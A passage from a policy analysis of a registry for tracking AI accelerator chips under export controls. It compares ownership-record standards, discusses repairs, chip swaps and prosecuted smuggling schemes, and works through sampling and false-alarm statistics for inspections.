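FDO would need two changes before a registry could use it. Its vouchers contain public keys without company names, and FIDO Alliance notes that an "owner" in the protocol may not be the legal owner. Each installation also starts a new voucher, with a new owner key and a new identification number for the device. The designers wanted to make it hard for outsiders to trace a device from one owner to the next, but a registry needs to do that. The device certificate stays the same, so a registry could use its key to link the old voucher to the new one.

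The manufacturer has far more control under BRSKI, an internet standard intended mainly for network equipment such as routers. In *Bootstrapping Remote Secure Key Infrastructure (BRSKI)*, by Pritikin, Richardson and colleagues, a new device requests a file that tells it which network to trust. This file is also called a voucher, but here the manufacturer's online service signs it. A device can change hands only if the manufacturer authorises the transfer, though the standard allows for a later version to drop this condition. A draft update, the IETF's *Voucher Artifact* (2025), keeps the manufacturer's service as the normal signer.

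An export authority might like this arrangement because Nvidia could refuse to approve a sale to a forbidden buyer. But Nvidia could also block a lawful second-hand sale that competed with its new products. If Nvidia went out of business, nobody could approve sales of its chips unless another company took over the service.

In BRSKI, the manufacturer's service also keeps a log of each device's previous owners, without their names. An optional ownership tracker can use sales records to identify which customer bought each device. Pritikin and colleagues doubt that one integrator could run such a tracker for several manufacturers, because it would need access to all their sales channels. An AI chip registry would face the same difficulty, although it would deal with fewer manufacturers and a law might require them to cooperate.

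The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body that writes standards for security chips in computers, defines a platform certificate that suits the server maker's parts list. The maker signs a list of the machine's components, which can include their serial numbers, and ties the list to the identity of the machine's security chip. A company that later adds or replaces a part can sign a supplementary certificate recording the change. The platform certificate has no field for the owner, so it remains valid when the machine is sold, but it can't show that a sale took place.

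AMD's signed file about a chip's origin is a hardware bill of materials, a list of what went into a piece of hardware and where it came from. A customer can send the file back to AMD, which checks it against its own records. An investigator could use this check to test a file from a reseller. The file covers only the path from design to finished silicon, before the first sale, so resale doesn't affect it.

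*End-to-End Traceability of ICs in Component Supply Chain for Fighting Against Recycling* (Zhang and Guin, 2020) addresses the sale of used chips as new ones. In nacicankaya's summary of the scheme, each company in the supply chain signs the ECID when it hands the chip on. This produces a history much like the binding records, and the manufacturer apparently doesn't have to approve later sales. But a chip can't prove its ECID by signature, so a dishonest owner could sell a different chip with a genuine chain of signatures if the buyer didn't check the ECID or the seller had rigged the reading.

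| Scheme | What the signature covers | Who signs | Can owners resell without the manufacturer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDO ownership voucher | The next owner's public key and a hash of the previous entry | Each owner in turn | Yes, unless the device or its owner has disabled resale |
| BRSKI voucher | The network that the device should trust | The manufacturer's service | No |
| Platform certificate | The machine's components and the identity of its security chip | The server maker, or a company that changes a part | Yes, but the certificate doesn't record the sale |
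| AMD's hardware bill of materials | The origin of the silicon | AMD | Yes, but the file doesn't record the sale |
| Zhang and Guin's scheme | The ECID and the handover | Each holder in turn | Apparently yes |

FDO's chain of owners is the best starting point for accelerators, extended to include registered company names and to continue recording owners after installation. Platform certificates could supply the parts lists. Requiring the manufacturer to approve every sale would be harder to justify, since a regulator that wants to block certain buyers can do so itself when it receives the filing.

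Chip companies have their own reasons to agree on a format. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, reports on a workshop it held in April 2025 with AMD, Intel, Qualcomm and others. Traceability was the companies' top goal, both for the following year and for 2028–2029. In later meetings, they decided to hold a workshop on traceability alone and to include companies that buy chips, such as large cloud providers and carmakers.

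They would still have to decide what ties the record to the chip. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Untrusted Analog Components Add Risks For Critical Infrastructure*, Daniel DiMase, chief executive of the security company Aerocyonics, said this could be a pattern from manufacturing variation, an embedded security circuit, or a die number tied to a certificate in the factory's database. A format that allowed all of these would suit more kinds of chips, but the regulator would have to know which kind each ownership record used, because a chip can't respond to a nonce using only a die number.

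### Chips already in use

A registry that enrolled only new chips would leave out the millions already in use. If Nvidia kept a copy of every device certificate it issued, it could write an enrolment record for each of these GPUs without physical access to them, and add the first customer from its shipping records. Owners would then have a year to claim their chips. The unclaimed entries would give investigators a list of GPUs to look for, though many would belong to owners who had simply missed the deadline.

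The owner of a running H100 or newer Nvidia data-center GPU can probably enrol it remotely by filing the chip's proof with the invoices that trace its ownership back to Nvidia's first customer. The server may need suitable software and settings, since Nvidia's instructions are for a confidential virtual machine. They require one later step only when confidential computing is on, which suggests that attestation also works with it off. A regulator should test this on common server models before setting a deadline.

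These chips usually have no signature from an earlier owner to protect against a false claim. A tenant who rented eight GPUs for an hour could enrol them before their owner did. The registry could leave each claim open to objections for 90 days and compare it with the invoices. Disputes would be easier to resolve if the server maker still had its sales records, which would show where the machine went after Nvidia sold the modules.

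Some GPUs with working keys would still need an inspector. Spares have to be installed in a server before they can sign anything. A military contractor's data center may have no outside connection, although staff could carry the regulator's random number in and the evidence out. If the regulator suspects that an owner is relaying answers from another building, an inspector has to visit. A team that could check 500 GPUs a day would need about 400 days to check one percent of the world's frontier chips, so the registry would have to choose its visits carefully.

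Other chips have no key that an outsider can use. The most important uncertain case is Nvidia's A100, the data-center GPU before the H100. It may hold a certificate from the factory, but Fleet Intelligence does not attest the A100, and owners would need Nvidia to confirm whether any other tool can. Until then, a registry could enrol an A100 by its board serial number and UUID, plus the ECID if an inspector can read it. The registry should mark the entry as unproven so nobody mistakes it for a record with a key. Adding a small security chip to the board would not help much, because a smuggler could move the chip to another board.

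The gap will matter less as these GPUs age. An A100 has a TPP of about 5,000, roughly a third of an H100's, and newer models are faster still.

The foundry's production list may be the best evidence for chips without keys, if nobody can alter it unnoticed. nacicankaya proposes that TSMC protect its list with a Merkle tree. TSMC would hash each chip's number, hash the results in pairs, and repeat this until only one hash remained. It would publish that hash and keep the list private. Changing any number on the list would change the hash, so outsiders could detect tampering. If the list had 20 million chips, TSMC could later prove that a particular chip was on it by disclosing that chip's number and about 25 hashes. The proof would be more convincing if TSMC had published the hash before any dispute about the chip began. An owner would still need invoices to show how the chip reached its racks.

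## Repair, chip swapping and relabelling

Each enrolled H100 has a record pairing its key fingerprint with its board's serial number. Accelerators break down and technicians replace them, so even an honest owner's records go out of date. Chinese industry sources told Reuters that an Nvidia GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair (BNN Bloomberg, *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms*, 2025). At that rate, 64 H100s would need between 13 and 32 repairs a year. If every repair put a different chip in the rack and nobody reported the swaps, an inspector could find about as many mismatches after a year of honest repairs as after the buyer sold 20 chips abroad.

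### Replacing boards and modules

Reuters's sources said that outside China, Nvidia usually replaces a defective GPU under warranty, which normally lasts three years. If the fault affects the whole baseboard, the customer may get a replacement baseboard with eight different modules. All eight module fingerprints and serial numbers then change, as does the baseboard's serial number. The server's serial number stays the same, so a list that identifies only servers would not show the repair.

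If one of the eight GPUs fails, a technician can replace its module. This changes only one fingerprint and one module serial number. An inspector who has all eight GPUs sign a nonce will then find one unknown fingerprint and seven known ones. The module labels would also show the replacement, if they are genuine.

Which records the owner has to correct depends on where the new module came from. If it was a spare that the owner had already enrolled, its binding record is still right, because the same chip is on the same module and belongs to the same company. Only the server's parts list needs updating. In a warranty replacement, the failed chip goes back to Nvidia and another arrives. Until somebody files both transfers, the owner's account lists a chip the owner no longer has and omits the replacement.

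### Moving a chip to another board

When a board fails but its chip still works, a repairer can move the chip package to another board, which is called a chip swap. The key fingerprint and ECID stay the same, but the board serial number changes to the new board's. The repairer may copy the old serial number into the new board's memory to keep the owner's inventory in order. An inspector who compared only serial numbers would then miss the swap. If the old number hadn't been copied, the inspector would mistake the repaired GPU for a different one, even though its fingerprint still matched.

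Workshops in China have moved chips in this way from the RTX 4090, a gaming card that US rules also restrict, to boards with twice the memory. A gaming card's memory chips sit on the board, so a new board can hold more of them. An H100's memory is inside the same package as the processor, so moving it to a new board adds no memory. The more likely reason to move an H100 is that its original board is broken.

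A smuggler might do the same physical work as an honest repairer to separate a chip from a serial number that investigators are looking for. A report of the new pairing between chip and serial number distinguishes the repair from the smuggling.

### Relabelled GPUs and false product names

In December 2025, US prosecutors announced Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation of a network that sent Nvidia GPUs to China. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison at a sentencing set for 18 February 2026.

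Hsu and his associates falsified the shipping papers. According to the US attorney, as reported in KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025), they described the goods as "adapter modules, adapter cards and computer servers". A false product name doesn't alter any identifier in the hardware. Customs officers can't power up every box, so they are most likely to catch the false name by comparing it with the declared weight, value and shipper. Once someone opens the box and switches on the GPU, its certificate identifies the real model.

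The Wire China, citing court documents, reports that Hsu paid Lenovo a deposit on one $55.6 million order for 300 baseboards, which held 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. A list of baseboard serial numbers would have had 300 entries for 2,400 chips.

The claims about labels come from unproven charges. Prosecutors charged Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in New York, with conspiring to smuggle goods. O'Neill's *Criminal Complaint* (2025), a BIS agent's sworn statement, alleges that Gong hired people to replace Nvidia's labels on GPUs in American warehouses. The new labels carried the name SANDKYAN, which investigators believe is a fake company. Agents visited a New Jersey warehouse in May 2025 and saw people changing the labels, and one worker told them he had done four or five such jobs for Gong.

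The *Criminal Complaint* (2025) by Fox, another BIS agent, covers a separate batch. It alleges that an employee of Benlin Yuan, head of an IT company in Virginia, removed the Nvidia labels without replacing them. Prosecutors charged Yuan with conspiring to violate export controls. They also accuse him of helping to prepare a false account of the customer after BIS detained the New Jersey shipment. Both men were in custody when the Justice Department announced the cases.

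Changing a label does not change the stored serial number or the device key, so an inspector with a running server could detect the relabelling. For GPUs on a pallet, a missing label or an unknown brand is itself a reason to look further.

If the original sellers had filed key fingerprints, the agents could have traced each detained GPU to its last reported owner. O'Neill instead traces one of Hsu's purchases to a New York warehouse through pickup and shipping records. These records link a consignment to a buyer but don't identify the chips in it.

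Fox writes that a conspirator, apparently in China, offered $1 million for the release of the detained GPUs, provided someone inspected them first. A buyer who insists on working chips also gets their device keys.

### Dummy servers

In March 2026, prosecutors in Manhattan charged three people over a much larger alleged scheme. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and posed as their end user. That figure covers everything the company bought, though press reports often give it as the value of the diverted servers. The release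 gives a value for diverted servers only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth allegedly went to China.

Prosecutors allege that the defendants staged thousands of non-working replica servers in place of machines that had already left. Some stood in a warehouse for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025. The defendants allegedly reused some of these replicas for a Commerce Department inspection, which *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) dates to December 2025. Before that inspection, according to the release, Sun and another broker put serial number stickers on the replicas and their boxes.

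Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* says that the stickers came from the real servers, but the Justice Department's release does not specify their origin. If they did come from the real servers, an inspector could have checked the number on each label against the manufacturer's sales list and found a match every time.

An inspector could expose a non-working replica without cryptography, by trying to switch it on. Device keys would matter if the company had shown working servers of the right model, like the 20 replacements in the 64-chip case.

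Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 and is due to be sentenced on 8 September 2027. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. No court has made a finding against the other two, Liaw and Chang. Chang is a fugitive. Liaw pleaded not guilty and was due to stand trial on 2 November 2026, but in mid-November The Straits Times' *US probes if Alice Huang helped smuggle Super Micro products* still reported only his not guilty plea.

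Super Micro is not a defendant. It says its current senior leaders did not know of the scheme (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Singapore is investigating possible false declarations about server purchases, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer*.

### Genuine labels and a false buyer

Smugglers can also lie about who will use the hardware without altering it or its labels. In October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, who owns a computer company in California. Prosecutors accuse him of sending more than $300 million worth of servers to China with documents that named users in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. The Los Angeles Times' *California man’s smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026) describes one order of 27 H100 servers for about $7.6 million. The packing list showed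 a shipment to Kuala Lumpur, but a co-conspirator allegedly told a Malaysian official by email that all 27 had gone on to China. Lui has been charged but not tried.

In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted eight people in a case involving 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 GPUs. According to UDN's *涉嫌非法轉賣高階伺服器至大陸案...是方經理今出庭 否認犯罪*, the buyer had declared it would install the servers in a rented data center in Taiwan. Staff from Nvidia's and Super Micro's Taiwanese offices inspected the site on 10 September 2025, before delivery. Prosecutors say an Nvidia manager knew the space could not hold 130 servers and hid this from Nvidia's reviewers. The defendants then allegedly sent 74 servers to China in four lots, some of them through Indonesia or Japan.

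The remaining 56 did not get past Taiwanese customs, which asked for an export permit. The forged permit application exposed the scheme. The charges are breach of trust and forgery. A manager at the data center company has denied guilt in court, and Nvidia says its own investigation found no sign that its employees knew of the diversion.

In September 2025, the site inspectors had no hardware to identify. If the seller had recorded the fingerprints and required a cryptographic response from the GPUs at the declared data center after delivery, the missing servers could have been discovered in January 2026, when the first lot left. A single check soon after delivery would not have been enough, because the buyer could have installed all the servers, passed the check and shipped them the next day.

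Prosecutors have also brought smaller cases. In November 2025, they charged four people with using falsified documents to export at least 50 H200s, several batches of H100s and ten HP supercomputers. *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports that a judge in California sentenced a defendant to one year and one day for conspiring to export AI chips to China.

### Boards that return from scrap

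When a chip fails, its board may still work, and a repairer may fit another chip to it. The board's old serial number is then paired with a new fingerprint. The same number could also appear on a forged label, because a scrapped board's serial number is genuine and no other machine carries it.

A registry can catch both if it records the scrapping of boards as well as chips. It would close the scrapped board's serial number and query any later filing that cited it. An honest repairer could answer with the record of the rebuild. A manufacturer can check its warranty records in a similar way, since a claim for a board it has already taken back should stand out.

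The table below gives what an inspector would read from the hardware after each event, compared with the record from before it.

| Event | Key fingerprint and ECID | Board serial number | Server serial number | Check that would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warranty replacement of an eight-GPU baseboard | Eight new | Eight new, plus a new one for the baseboard | Same | Reading the module labels, or attestation |
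| Replacement of one module | One new | One new | Same | Reading the module labels, or attestation |
| Chip swap to another board | Same | New, unless the repairer copies the old one | Same | Comparing the fingerprint and the board's label with the record |
| Moved or replaced label | Same | New on the label, same in memory | Same, unless someone also changes the server's label | Comparing the label with the stored number, then attestation |
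| Dummy server with a real server's labels | None | None from a working GPU | Same on the label | Switching the server on |
| False product name on the box or invoice | Same | Same | Same | Comparing the name with the weight and value, or opening the box |
| Genuine server sent to a false buyer | Same | Same | Same | Repeated attestation at the declared site |
| Scrapped board's number on another GPU | New | Same as the scrapped board's | Depends on the server | Searching the registry for closed serial numbers |

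Attestation alone would miss the false product name and the false buyer if nobody ever ran it on the chips. A serial number check would miss a dummy server with the right labels. A chip swap with a copied number can pass every check because the chip is the right one. An inspector would find the new board only if its label still showed a different number.

### The repair trade in China

Nvidia cannot legally repair or replace restricted GPUs in China. Company spokesman John Rizzo said it provides no support or repairs for such products (Maruccia, *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*). Independent workshops repair them instead, and neither repairing nor selling them is illegal there.

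Reuters found about a dozen such companies in July 2025, mostly repairing H100s and A100s. The owners of one had fixed gaming GPUs for 15 years and began repairing AI chips in late 2024. Demand was so strong that they set up a separate company, which repaired up to 500 AI chips a month and had a test room with space for 256 servers. It charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan ($1,400 to $2,800) per GPU. Another company had switched from renting out GPUs to repairing them. It could repair up to 200 a month and charged about 10 percent of a GPU's original price.

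At full capacity, these two companies could repair 8,400 chips a year, far fewer than may need it. If the 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling each needed a repair every two to five years, owners would need between 93,000 and 233,000 repairs a year. Many of those chips were probably too new to fail in mid-2025. As they age, the repair trade would have to grow a great deal, or owners would have to throw broken chips away. The estimate is rough because Reuters's figure for a GPU's life came from people in the industry and some of the chips in Chinese data centers run around the clock.

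Reuters lists services including software tests, fan repairs, diagnosing and repairing circuit board and memory faults, and replacing broken parts. Most of these services don't change a chip's identifiers. But if a workshop builds one working accelerator from two broken ones, the result has one unit's device key and the other's board serial number, a pair that no earlier record would contain.

Smuggled chips disappear from Nvidia's warranty records unless someone returns one through a company in another country. That return would be a valuable lead, because Nvidia could compare the serial number with the original sale and ask how the claimant got the chip.

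### What a lawful repair should file

An honest owner needs a way to explain a new chip or a new board before an inspector finds it. A repair filing could do this with four entries:

- **The old pair:** the key fingerprint and board serial number on record before the repair.
- **The new pair:** the fingerprint and board serial number afterwards, with a signed answer from the chip now in the server.
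- **The repairer's signature:** a statement of who did the work and when.
- **The fate of the removed part:** whether it went back to the manufacturer, became a spare, went to another buyer or was destroyed.

Suppose one of the buyer's H100s has a fingerprint beginning 7c1e and is mounted on board 0417, giving the pair 7c1e/0417. If Nvidia replaces the whole module, the pair might become a902/2288. If a repairer moves the old chip to board 2288, the pair becomes 7c1e/2288 and an empty board is left over. If a repairer puts a new chip on the old board, the pair becomes a902/0417 and somebody has to account for the leftover accelerator.

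A dead chip can't sign anything, so the repairer would have to look up its fingerprint from the board's serial number. A dishonest owner could exploit this by reporting a working chip as dead. The registry should leave the removed chip on the owner's account until the manufacturer, a recycler or a new owner signs for it. If the buyer in the 64-chip case had sold 20 chips abroad and reported 20 failures, it would still have to hand over 20 dead chips. If the chips allow it, the manufacturer could read the ECIDs of a few returned packages to check that they match the filing.

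Large operators often employ their own technicians, whose signatures add little when the operator itself is under suspicion. A receipt from outside the company is much better evidence. Some operators may have security rules against sending failed hardware away, and they would need a witness to its destruction.

A regulator could also check whether the number of repair filings is plausible. Based on the range Reuters reported, 64 GPUs should need one to three repairs a month, so 20 in one month would justify a visit. Three years with none would also justify one, because the servers might be dummies, which don't break down. The regulator should take the expected rate for each model from manufacturers' return records, since a lightly used data center could have far fewer failures than a busy one.

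Many repairs would need no filing. Replacing a fan or a cable, or updating the firmware, leaves the chip paired with the same board. Installing an enrolled spare that the owner already has requires only a new line in the server's parts list. The filing duty could be limited to repairs that create a new pairing of chip and board or remove a chip from the owner's possession.

### The cost to repairers and resellers

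Repairers could reasonably object that even this is too much of a burden. A small workshop would have to register, protect a signing key and take the blame for copying errors. Owners might throw away a repairable GPU to avoid the trouble, and second-hand buyers might refuse a chip with a gap in its history. The rule could also give the manufacturer control of repair. Nvidia has told Reuters that only it and its authorised partners can provide the service customers need. If a registry accepted only their signatures, independent repair would become effectively unlawful.

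Manufacturers already have to log returns by serial number, because a warranty depends on which unit the customer bought and whether the manufacturer has already replaced it. In a warranty replacement, the manufacturer knows which boards are being swapped and receives the removed part. It could therefore add both fingerprints from its factory records and submit the filing itself, leaving the owner little to do beyond confirming it.

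The reply is much weaker for other repairs. If GPUs first fail at an even rate between their second and fifth years, only a third of those failures fall within a three-year warranty. The manufacturer's return log also omits independent repairs and sales between data centers. According to Maruccia, Nvidia's spokesman said its export control system tracks all GPU transactions, including second-hand sales of older models. If that is right, Nvidia could supply much of the missing history, but the claim is hard to reconcile with the hundreds of thousands or more frontier chips that have no known owner.

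The paperwork need not cost much. Half an hour of a technician's time at $60 an hour would add $30 to a repair, or 1 to 2 percent of the price at the larger Chinese workshop. The operator's software can collect the signed response from the repaired GPU. A repair monopoly is a more serious danger. To guard against it, the registry should open accounts to any identifiable repair business, whether or not the manufacturer has authorised it.

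Resellers need some protection when earlier owners fail to report repairs. A company that buys 100 used H100s might find that three have fingerprints registered to different boards because of unreported repairs. The registry could accept a late filing if the chips prove possession of their keys and the seller supplies the repair invoices. Otherwise, the buyer would have good reason not to report the three accelerators, which are genuine but look like contraband.

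## Matching filings against attested chips

A company that buys 100 used H100s and finds three with unexpected fingerprints can investigate each one by hand. A regulator with filings for a million chips needs a program to compare filings with hardware and sort the mismatches, so investigators can start with the ones that look like smuggling.

### The three lists

The program has three inputs. The filed list contains the chips a company claims to own, with a key fingerprint and board serial number for each. The attested list contains the chips that signed a nonce at the company's site. It gives each chip's fingerprint, taken from the signed evidence, and the serial number the inspector read from the board at the same time. The identity database supplies the board and owner from each chip's latest binding record, along with every current filing that cites the chip.

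BIS has little today that could serve as a filed list. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that BIS's license applications and export filings record cumulative shipments rather than what a site holds now. Data Center Validated End Users, which BIS approves in advance, are an exception because they must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

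An owner of newer Nvidia GPUs could draw up an attested list with Fleet Intelligence. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide*, its inventory report comes as a CSV file. But the owner can filter the report by location, group or tag, and anyone can edit a CSV file. The regulator should therefore ask for the signed evidence and build the attested list itself.

### The procedure

The program takes every fingerprint that appears on the filed list or the attested list and assigns it to a class by the first of these tests that applies:

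1. If the database doesn't contain the fingerprint, the class is "absent key".
2. If two companies' current filings claim the fingerprint, the class is "double claim".
3. If the database names a different owner, the class is "other owner".
4. If the fingerprint is on the filed list but not the attested list, the class is "not seen".
5. If it is on the attested list but not the filed list, the class is "unfiled".
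6. If the serial number on the board differs from the one in the filing or the database, the class is "wrong board".
7. Otherwise, the class is "full match".

The order matters because a chip can fail several tests. For example, a chip that two companies claim may also be missing from the site, and recording only "double claim" would hide its absence. The program should therefore also record whether each chip responded.

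In the 64-chip case, the program would return 84 results for 64 occupied slots. It would class 44 chips as full matches, the 20 that the buyer sold abroad as "not seen", and the 20 borrowed from the sister company as "other owner".

| Class | Innocent cause | Suspect cause |
|---|---|---|
| Full match | The filing is correct | The owner relayed the answer from another site |
| Wrong board | Nobody reported a repair | Someone moved the chip to hide its history |
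| Other owner | The previous owner never signed the transfer | The company borrowed the chip for the inspection |
| Double claim | An operator and its finance company both filed a leased chip | A seller signed the same chip over to two buyers |
| Absent key | A clerk mistyped the fingerprint | The chip left the factory without enrolment, or someone deleted its record |
| Not seen | The chip is switched off or away for repair | The owner sold the chip and didn't report it |
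| Unfiled | The company bought the chip after it filed | The company is hiding computing power |

A key missing from the database is much more serious on the attested list than on the filed list, because a clerk can mistype a fingerprint in a filing, while the program takes attested fingerprints directly from the evidence. If a chip with a valid manufacturer's certificate isn't in the database, the manufacturer failed to enrol it, someone removed its record, or someone certified it with a stolen signing key. The published hash that nacicankaya proposes for TSMC's list would expose a removal, for example by an employee helping smugglers.

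When a chip is not seen, the regulator must also decide who is responsible for it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes making the latest holder in the chain of custody responsible for a diverted chip.

### A filing of 1,000 GPUs

Suppose an operator files 1,000 GPUs and an inspector receives 1,000 valid answers at its site. A repairer has moved nine of the chips to new boards without telling anyone. Four are second-hand, and their previous owner never signed them over. A finance company has also filed three that it leases to the operator. A clerk mistyped six fingerprints. The operator has sold 12 chips abroad, filled their slots with 12 borrowed GPUs, and copied the old serial numbers onto the borrowed boards' labels and into their memory.

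The table shows how many filed entries the inspector would question if the filings contained only counts, only board serial numbers, or both serial numbers and keys. It assumes that the database also records owners by serial number.

| Class | Filed entries | Flags from counts | Flags from serial numbers | Flags from serial numbers and keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full match | 966 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
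| Wrong board | 9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Other owner | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Double claim | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Absent key | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Not seen | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Total | 1,000 | 0 | 16 | 34 |

The count matches exactly. Checking serial numbers raises 16 flags, all with innocent causes, and misses the 12 chips that the company sold. Unlike checking the keys, it also can't show that the nine repaired chips are still there on different boards.

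Using keys creates extra paperwork too, because the program also reports the 12 borrowed GPUs, which belong to another company, and the six chips whose filed entries contain typing errors, which makes them appear unfiled. It can clear the typing errors automatically by pairing each filed entry with an attested chip that has the same board serial number and nearly the same fingerprint.

That shortcut needs a safeguard, since the borrowed GPUs have the same serial numbers as the chips they replaced. The program should clear a pair only if the filed fingerprint is absent from the database and the attested chip is on the company's own account. A mistyped fingerprint passes this test because it has a negligible chance of matching another enrolled chip. The 12 sold chips fail it because their fingerprints are in the database. Serial numbers offer less protection against typing errors. If a manufacturer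 issues them in sequence, one wrong digit may well give the number of another company's board.

The number of unreported repairs to expect is quite uncertain. Cui and colleagues, whom Avellar and Grunewald cite, studied 1,056 A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing center and found that technicians replaced about 4.5 per 1,000 each year. The Chinese industry sources who spoke to Reuters implied 200 to 500 repairs per 1,000 GPUs each year. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because many repairs don't involve a replacement and the GPUs in China may be used more heavily. Still, a regulator that treated the higher rate as normal could easily dismiss a real diversion as maintenance.

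### Sampling chips that cannot attest

Some of the chips on a filed list can't sign a nonce because they are too old, switched off or in storage. Inspectors have to examine these physically, and they rarely have time to examine them all. Scher and Thiergart propose checking that a random sample of the chips registered at a site are actually there. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) recommends that inspectors specify the sample by unique identifier and carry out inspections at random times and on short notice.

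Inspectors have to draw their sample from the filed list rather than from the racks. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) describes a hypothetical cloud company that buys 8,000 GPUs a year, smuggles 80 percent of them to China and rents out the rest as cover. Inspectors who picked GPUs from the company's racks would see only the 1,600 that stayed. If they instead drew two entries at random from the filed list, they would have a 96 percent chance of asking for at least one GPU that the company no longer had.

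In general, suppose a company files N chips, k of them are bad (missing or swapped), and inspectors check n. The chance of finding at least one bad chip is:

P = 1 − C(N−k, n) / C(N, n)

C(N, n) is the number of samples of n chips that inspectors could draw from N chips. If k of the N chips are bad, C(N−k, n) is the number of those samples that contain no bad chips. Dividing the second number by the first gives the chance of missing every bad chip. With N = 10,000, k = 100 and n = 300, this is 4.7 percent, so the inspectors have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

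| Bad chips among 10,000 | Chance that a sample of 300 finds one | Sample needed for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | About 290 |
| 10 | 26% | About 2,600 |
| 5 | 14% | About 4,500 |
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |

Sampling can therefore catch large diversions with little effort, but it often misses small ones. Repeating it helps somewhat. If the same ten chips stay missing for three years and the inspectors draw a fresh sample of 300 each year, their chance of noticing rises from 26 percent after the first year to 60 percent after the third.

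Attestation makes the samples more useful. If 7,000 of the 10,000 chips attest successfully, the inspectors can take all 300 samples from the other 3,000. If five of those 3,000 are bad, the chance of finding at least one rises from 14 to 41 percent. A dishonest owner would want to claim that its missing H100s were old models without usable keys, but the database would list them as H100s.

The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every bad chip they examine. If they recognised only half, because some had convincing labels, the 95 percent in the first row would fall to about 78 percent. Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening chips by serial number, then confirming the result by attestation with the chip powered on, which is slower but harder to fool. Chips without usable keys would need an ECID reading instead.

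IAPS calculated that BIS could have 90 percent confidence of detecting 10,000 smuggled chips by sampling 500 out of a million, or 4,600 out of 10 million. For both samples, the formula gives about 99 percent if every check is perfect and at least 90 percent if inspectors recognise only half of the smuggled chips they check, so the sample sizes leave a sensible margin for error.

Schneider, Fist and Heim (2023) estimated in *How to Enforce The Chip Ban* that 5,000 inspections a year would give more than 90 percent confidence that nobody was smuggling chips on the scale of a supercomputer. With 10 million chips on the list, the formula gives 90 percent confidence of detecting smuggling when about 4,600 chips are missing, which fits their description of a supercomputer as a machine with thousands of chips. They put the cost at less than $5 million a year, or under $1,000 per inspection. IAPS's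 estimate, which also covers running the registry, is $10 million to $12 million.

Inspectors could save on travel by having owners send chips to them. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS pick serial numbers at random and give owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. The deadline makes it hard for an owner to bring a chip back from another country in time. Staff there could also examine the chip more thoroughly than an inspector in a server room, though they would need training to recognise a replica or a swapped serial number. For an H100, the owner would have to send the whole module, and BIS could lend a replacement from a reserve.

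### False alarms

In a registry of a million chips, a clerical error rate of 0.5 percent would produce 5,000 false mismatches. The number of smuggled chips investigators would find alongside them depends on how many of the million are diverted, which nobody knows.

Suppose that one chip in 1,000 is diverted, that the program flags 95 percent of diverted chips, and that clerical errors are the only cause of false flags. Bayes's rule gives the probability that a flagged chip is diverted:

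P(diverted | flag) = (0.95 × 0.001) / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.005 × 0.999) ≈ 0.16

The program would flag 950 diverted chips and 4,995 honest ones, so about one flag in six would be real. The answer changes greatly with the assumed rate of diversion:

| Diverted chips per million | Real flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 4,998 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 4,995 | 16% |
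| 20,000 | 19,000 | 4,900 | 79% |

The top row corresponds roughly to 10,000 smuggled chips, the low end of the CNAS estimate for 2024, out of 20.2 million frontier chips worldwide. The bottom row is close to the share implied by the central estimate of 466,000 chips through 2025. Epoch AI also counts almost 300,000 H100-equivalents in alleged diverted or missing chips by the end of 2025, although prosecutors have not yet proved most of these allegations in court. The top row therefore looks too low for the whole market, but it might suit a registry that mostly covers large, well-known companies.

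The 0.5 percent error rate is an assumption too. Nobody appears to have published a measured rate for accelerator inventories, so the best comparisons come from other fields. In 2014, SIGAR, the US inspector general for Afghanistan reconstruction, audited the records of weapons supplied to Afghan forces. Of 474,823 serial numbers in one database, 43 percent had missing or duplicate information, and 24,520 appeared two or three times. Staff typed the data by hand into two systems that weren't linked.

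Those repeated serial numbers alone make up about 5 percent of the list. At that rate, a registry of a million chips would have around 50,000 false mismatches. A few chip companies with modern inventory software would probably make fewer errors than a wartime weapons program did, but the program shows what can happen when two organisations keep separate lists by hand.

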